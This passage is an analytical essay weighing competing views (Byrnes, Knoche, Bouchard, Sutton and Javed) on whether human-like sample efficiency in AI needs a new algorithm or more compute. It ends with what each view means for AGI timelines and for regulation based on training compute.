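Part of the reasoning is in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where Byrnes argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is one bit per 1,000 synapses, or 12.5 gigabytes in total, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up about 1.1 trillion bits. Knoche's cautious baseline of one parameter for each of 150 trillion synapses gives 75 terabytes at 4 bits each, 6,000 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes and Knoche disagree about how much of the brain's structure matters, and no measurement has settled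 the question.

Byrnes considers why no one has found the algorithm already. He concedes that valuable technologies seldom arrive suddenly, long after they became possible, but notes that it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. His main reply is that the brain exists, so the algorithm must too. This is a good reason to think the algorithm exists, but it doesn't indicate how long the search will take. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses.

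If Byrnes is right, learning will not move gradually from pre-training into deployment. He expects the new kind of system to look unimpressive until perhaps two years before it becomes superintelligent, and possibly until the final training run. Developers would have little reason to release an early version when a few more months of research would produce a far better one.

### Paying for data with computation

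Knoche thinks AI systems can match human sample efficiency without a major discovery. He attributes most of the current gap to people's earlier learning, the size of the brain and developers' choice to deploy small models. He expects known methods, including world models, replay, generated data and better continual learning, to close the rest. Most of these methods use extra computation to learn more from each real example, so he expects human-like learning to need more compute than frontier systems use now.

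The experimental results mostly support his view. Slowrun contestants used at least 200 times the compute that training on more text would have needed, and self-distillation took 2.5 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. A few changes, such as smaller batches and reshuffled text, needed almost no extra compute but brought only small gains. Knoche's own example of a method that saves both data and compute is training on cellular automata, but most of that benefit disappeared when other researchers improved the baseline.

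However, all these methods are variations on current training. Their results suggest that saving data with today's techniques takes a lot of compute, but they don't show how much an undiscovered algorithm would need, so they are consistent with Byrnes's view.

Knoche also doubts that automation depends on better sample efficiency. A trained model costs little to copy, so even one that needed 100 times as much data as a person could take over many jobs. Suppose it costs $1 billion to collect the data and train a model for one occupation. If a million people do that work, the cost is $1,000 per worker, which a company could recover within weeks. If only 100 people do it, the cost is $10 million per worker. On this view, people would keep rare jobs and jobs that change faster than developers can retrain a model, and learning during deployment would matter most in those jobs.

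### The case for a long wait

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that language models lack something fundamental but draws the opposite conclusion. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard argues that language models have made no progress on any of them, that each needs a breakthrough in basic science, and that nobody can predict such breakthroughs. Bouchard concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that there is no point in guessing whether it will take 30 years or 120.

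Bouchard's claim of no progress is too strong. GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed, and Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of other players. Bouchard's main example of inefficiency is AlphaStar, which trained on 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, equivalent to about 18.5 years of continuous play, before it began playing against itself. AlphaStar had no broad pre-training, so the amount of data it needed is little guide to how much a broadly pre-trained model would need. Bouchard is closer to the truth about writing new knowledge into the weights, since every published method still loses something.

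Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Such confidence about a date is hard to reconcile with the view that scientific breakthroughs are unpredictable. If the probability is spread evenly across Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years from mid-2025, about an eighth of it falls before the end of 2032. Anyone who gave Byrnes's account even a 1 percent chance of being right would therefore already be above 1 in 1,000, before considering any other way to build AGI.

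Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, shares some of Bouchard's doubts about scaling. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* reports Sutskever's view that an age of research has replaced the age of scaling, and that neural networks do not generalize well enough. It also cites a survey in which 76 percent of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

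Poor generalization and poor sample efficiency are closely related. A person who hears that Priya must approve one large invoice will probably apply the rule to the next supplier's invoices, while a model that generalizes badly needs an example from each supplier. Sutskever's view therefore supports the search for better learning algorithms. Neither his view nor the survey shows whether that search will take decades, because an expert can doubt scaling and still expect a breakthrough soon.

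### Laboratories founded to find better algorithms

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They explain their reasoning in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

They base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains many other minds. Whatever a system knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the system does better if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. Sutton considers generated training data "a big mistake" for the same reason. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To simulate its surroundings, engineers would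 first have to work out a good deal about the problem themselves, while a drone that learned from its own flights could correct its own errors. He accepts simulated practice as long as the agent learns the simulator and keeps updating it.

Javed also objects to pooling data from many users, whose different needs compete for the same weights.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Ordinary training multiplies every weight's adjustment by the same learning rate. Sutton would give each weight its own, so that weight $i$ changes according to

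$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The system would learn the rates $\eta_i$ as well as the weights. Most rates would become tiny, which would protect what the network already knows, while a few weights stayed free to change quickly. The second change is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. An ordinary network has random weights only at the start, and Sutton says that it gradually uses up the variety they provide.

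The two changes suit different problems seen in the experiments on weight updates. Separate learning rates could reduce forgetting, much as updating only the relevant memory slots did. New random units could help a network that has become worse at learning, as happened to the model that rehearsed old facts while studying new ones. But Javed says developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with these methods, because the model has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else.

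Oak Lab's founders hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. Their longer-term target is a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, because keeping the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts by itself. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a 100-fold gain over ten years but only a 10-fold gain over five. The system would therefore have to run on 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in ten years, or on 200 watts to reach it in five. Oak Lab has not demonstrated such a system.

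Flapping Airplanes, another new laboratory, raised $180 million in its first funding round at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to the Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). Start-ups usually raise far less before they have a product. The investors included Google Ventures and Sequoia. The founders take inspiration from biology and want to build models that learn without massive data sets.

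In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn gives Sequoia's reasons for partnering with the laboratory. He argues that data now limits AI more than compute does, and that general intelligence may be two or three research breakthroughs away. He therefore thinks the laboratory should make many bets over five to ten years, most of them with a low chance of success. He also says that developers have run out of internet text, but the published estimates are that they will have used all of it by around 2028.

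The valuation is weak evidence about whether the research will succeed. If investors thought the company would be worth $150 billion with a breakthrough and nothing without one, a 1 percent chance of success would justify a price of $1.5 billion, ignoring the years of waiting. The investment does let a team pursue sample efficiency for several years without first beating existing products. Javed thinks this matters because a new kind of algorithm will probably perform worse than current models before it performs better, and large laboratories can't risk releasing something worse.

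### What this means for rules based on training compute

Governments can use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate, because large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. Whether this keeps working depends heavily on whether Byrnes or Knoche is right.

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so Llama 3 70B took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ and Chinchilla, a 2022 model, about $6 \times 10^{23}$. Byrnes's system would use about a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, or $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which a card that did 100 trillion operations a second would finish in about 68 days. A rule that covered only models trained with at least as much compute as Llama 3 70B would miss this system, which would use about a ten-thousandth of that amount. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would also cover a huge number of harmless projects.

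Byrnes accordingly expects tens of thousands of people and organisations to be able to train a superintelligent system once the method is public. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know where the big data centres are and what they run. The researchers he worries about experiment with small models and publish their code, and he thinks regulation of this work is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. Tests before release would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning could lack a dangerous ability when tested and acquire it later.

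Knoche concludes that limits on training compute will remain useful because sample-efficient learning will need a lot of compute. He thinks training AGI is unlikely to take less than 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer card can provide. That minimum alone wouldn't make the rule in the example work, because a thousand times Byrnes's figure is only Chinchilla's compute, about a tenth of the threshold. The rule would work if Knoche is also right that human-like learning needs more compute than today's frontier models. He is less confident about limiting who can run a finished model, which might fit on a consumer card even if training it took a data centre.

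Learning in deployment would complicate such rules even if Knoche is right, because it spreads the computation over time and across many customers. If 1,000 companies each used 0.1 percent of a model's original training compute to teach it their work, together they would use as much as the developer did, but each would be far below the European Commission's threshold of one third for a modified model. A regulator that counted only the training before release would miss all of this compute, including any used for simulated practice, so the rules would have to count the compute used for learning both before and after release.
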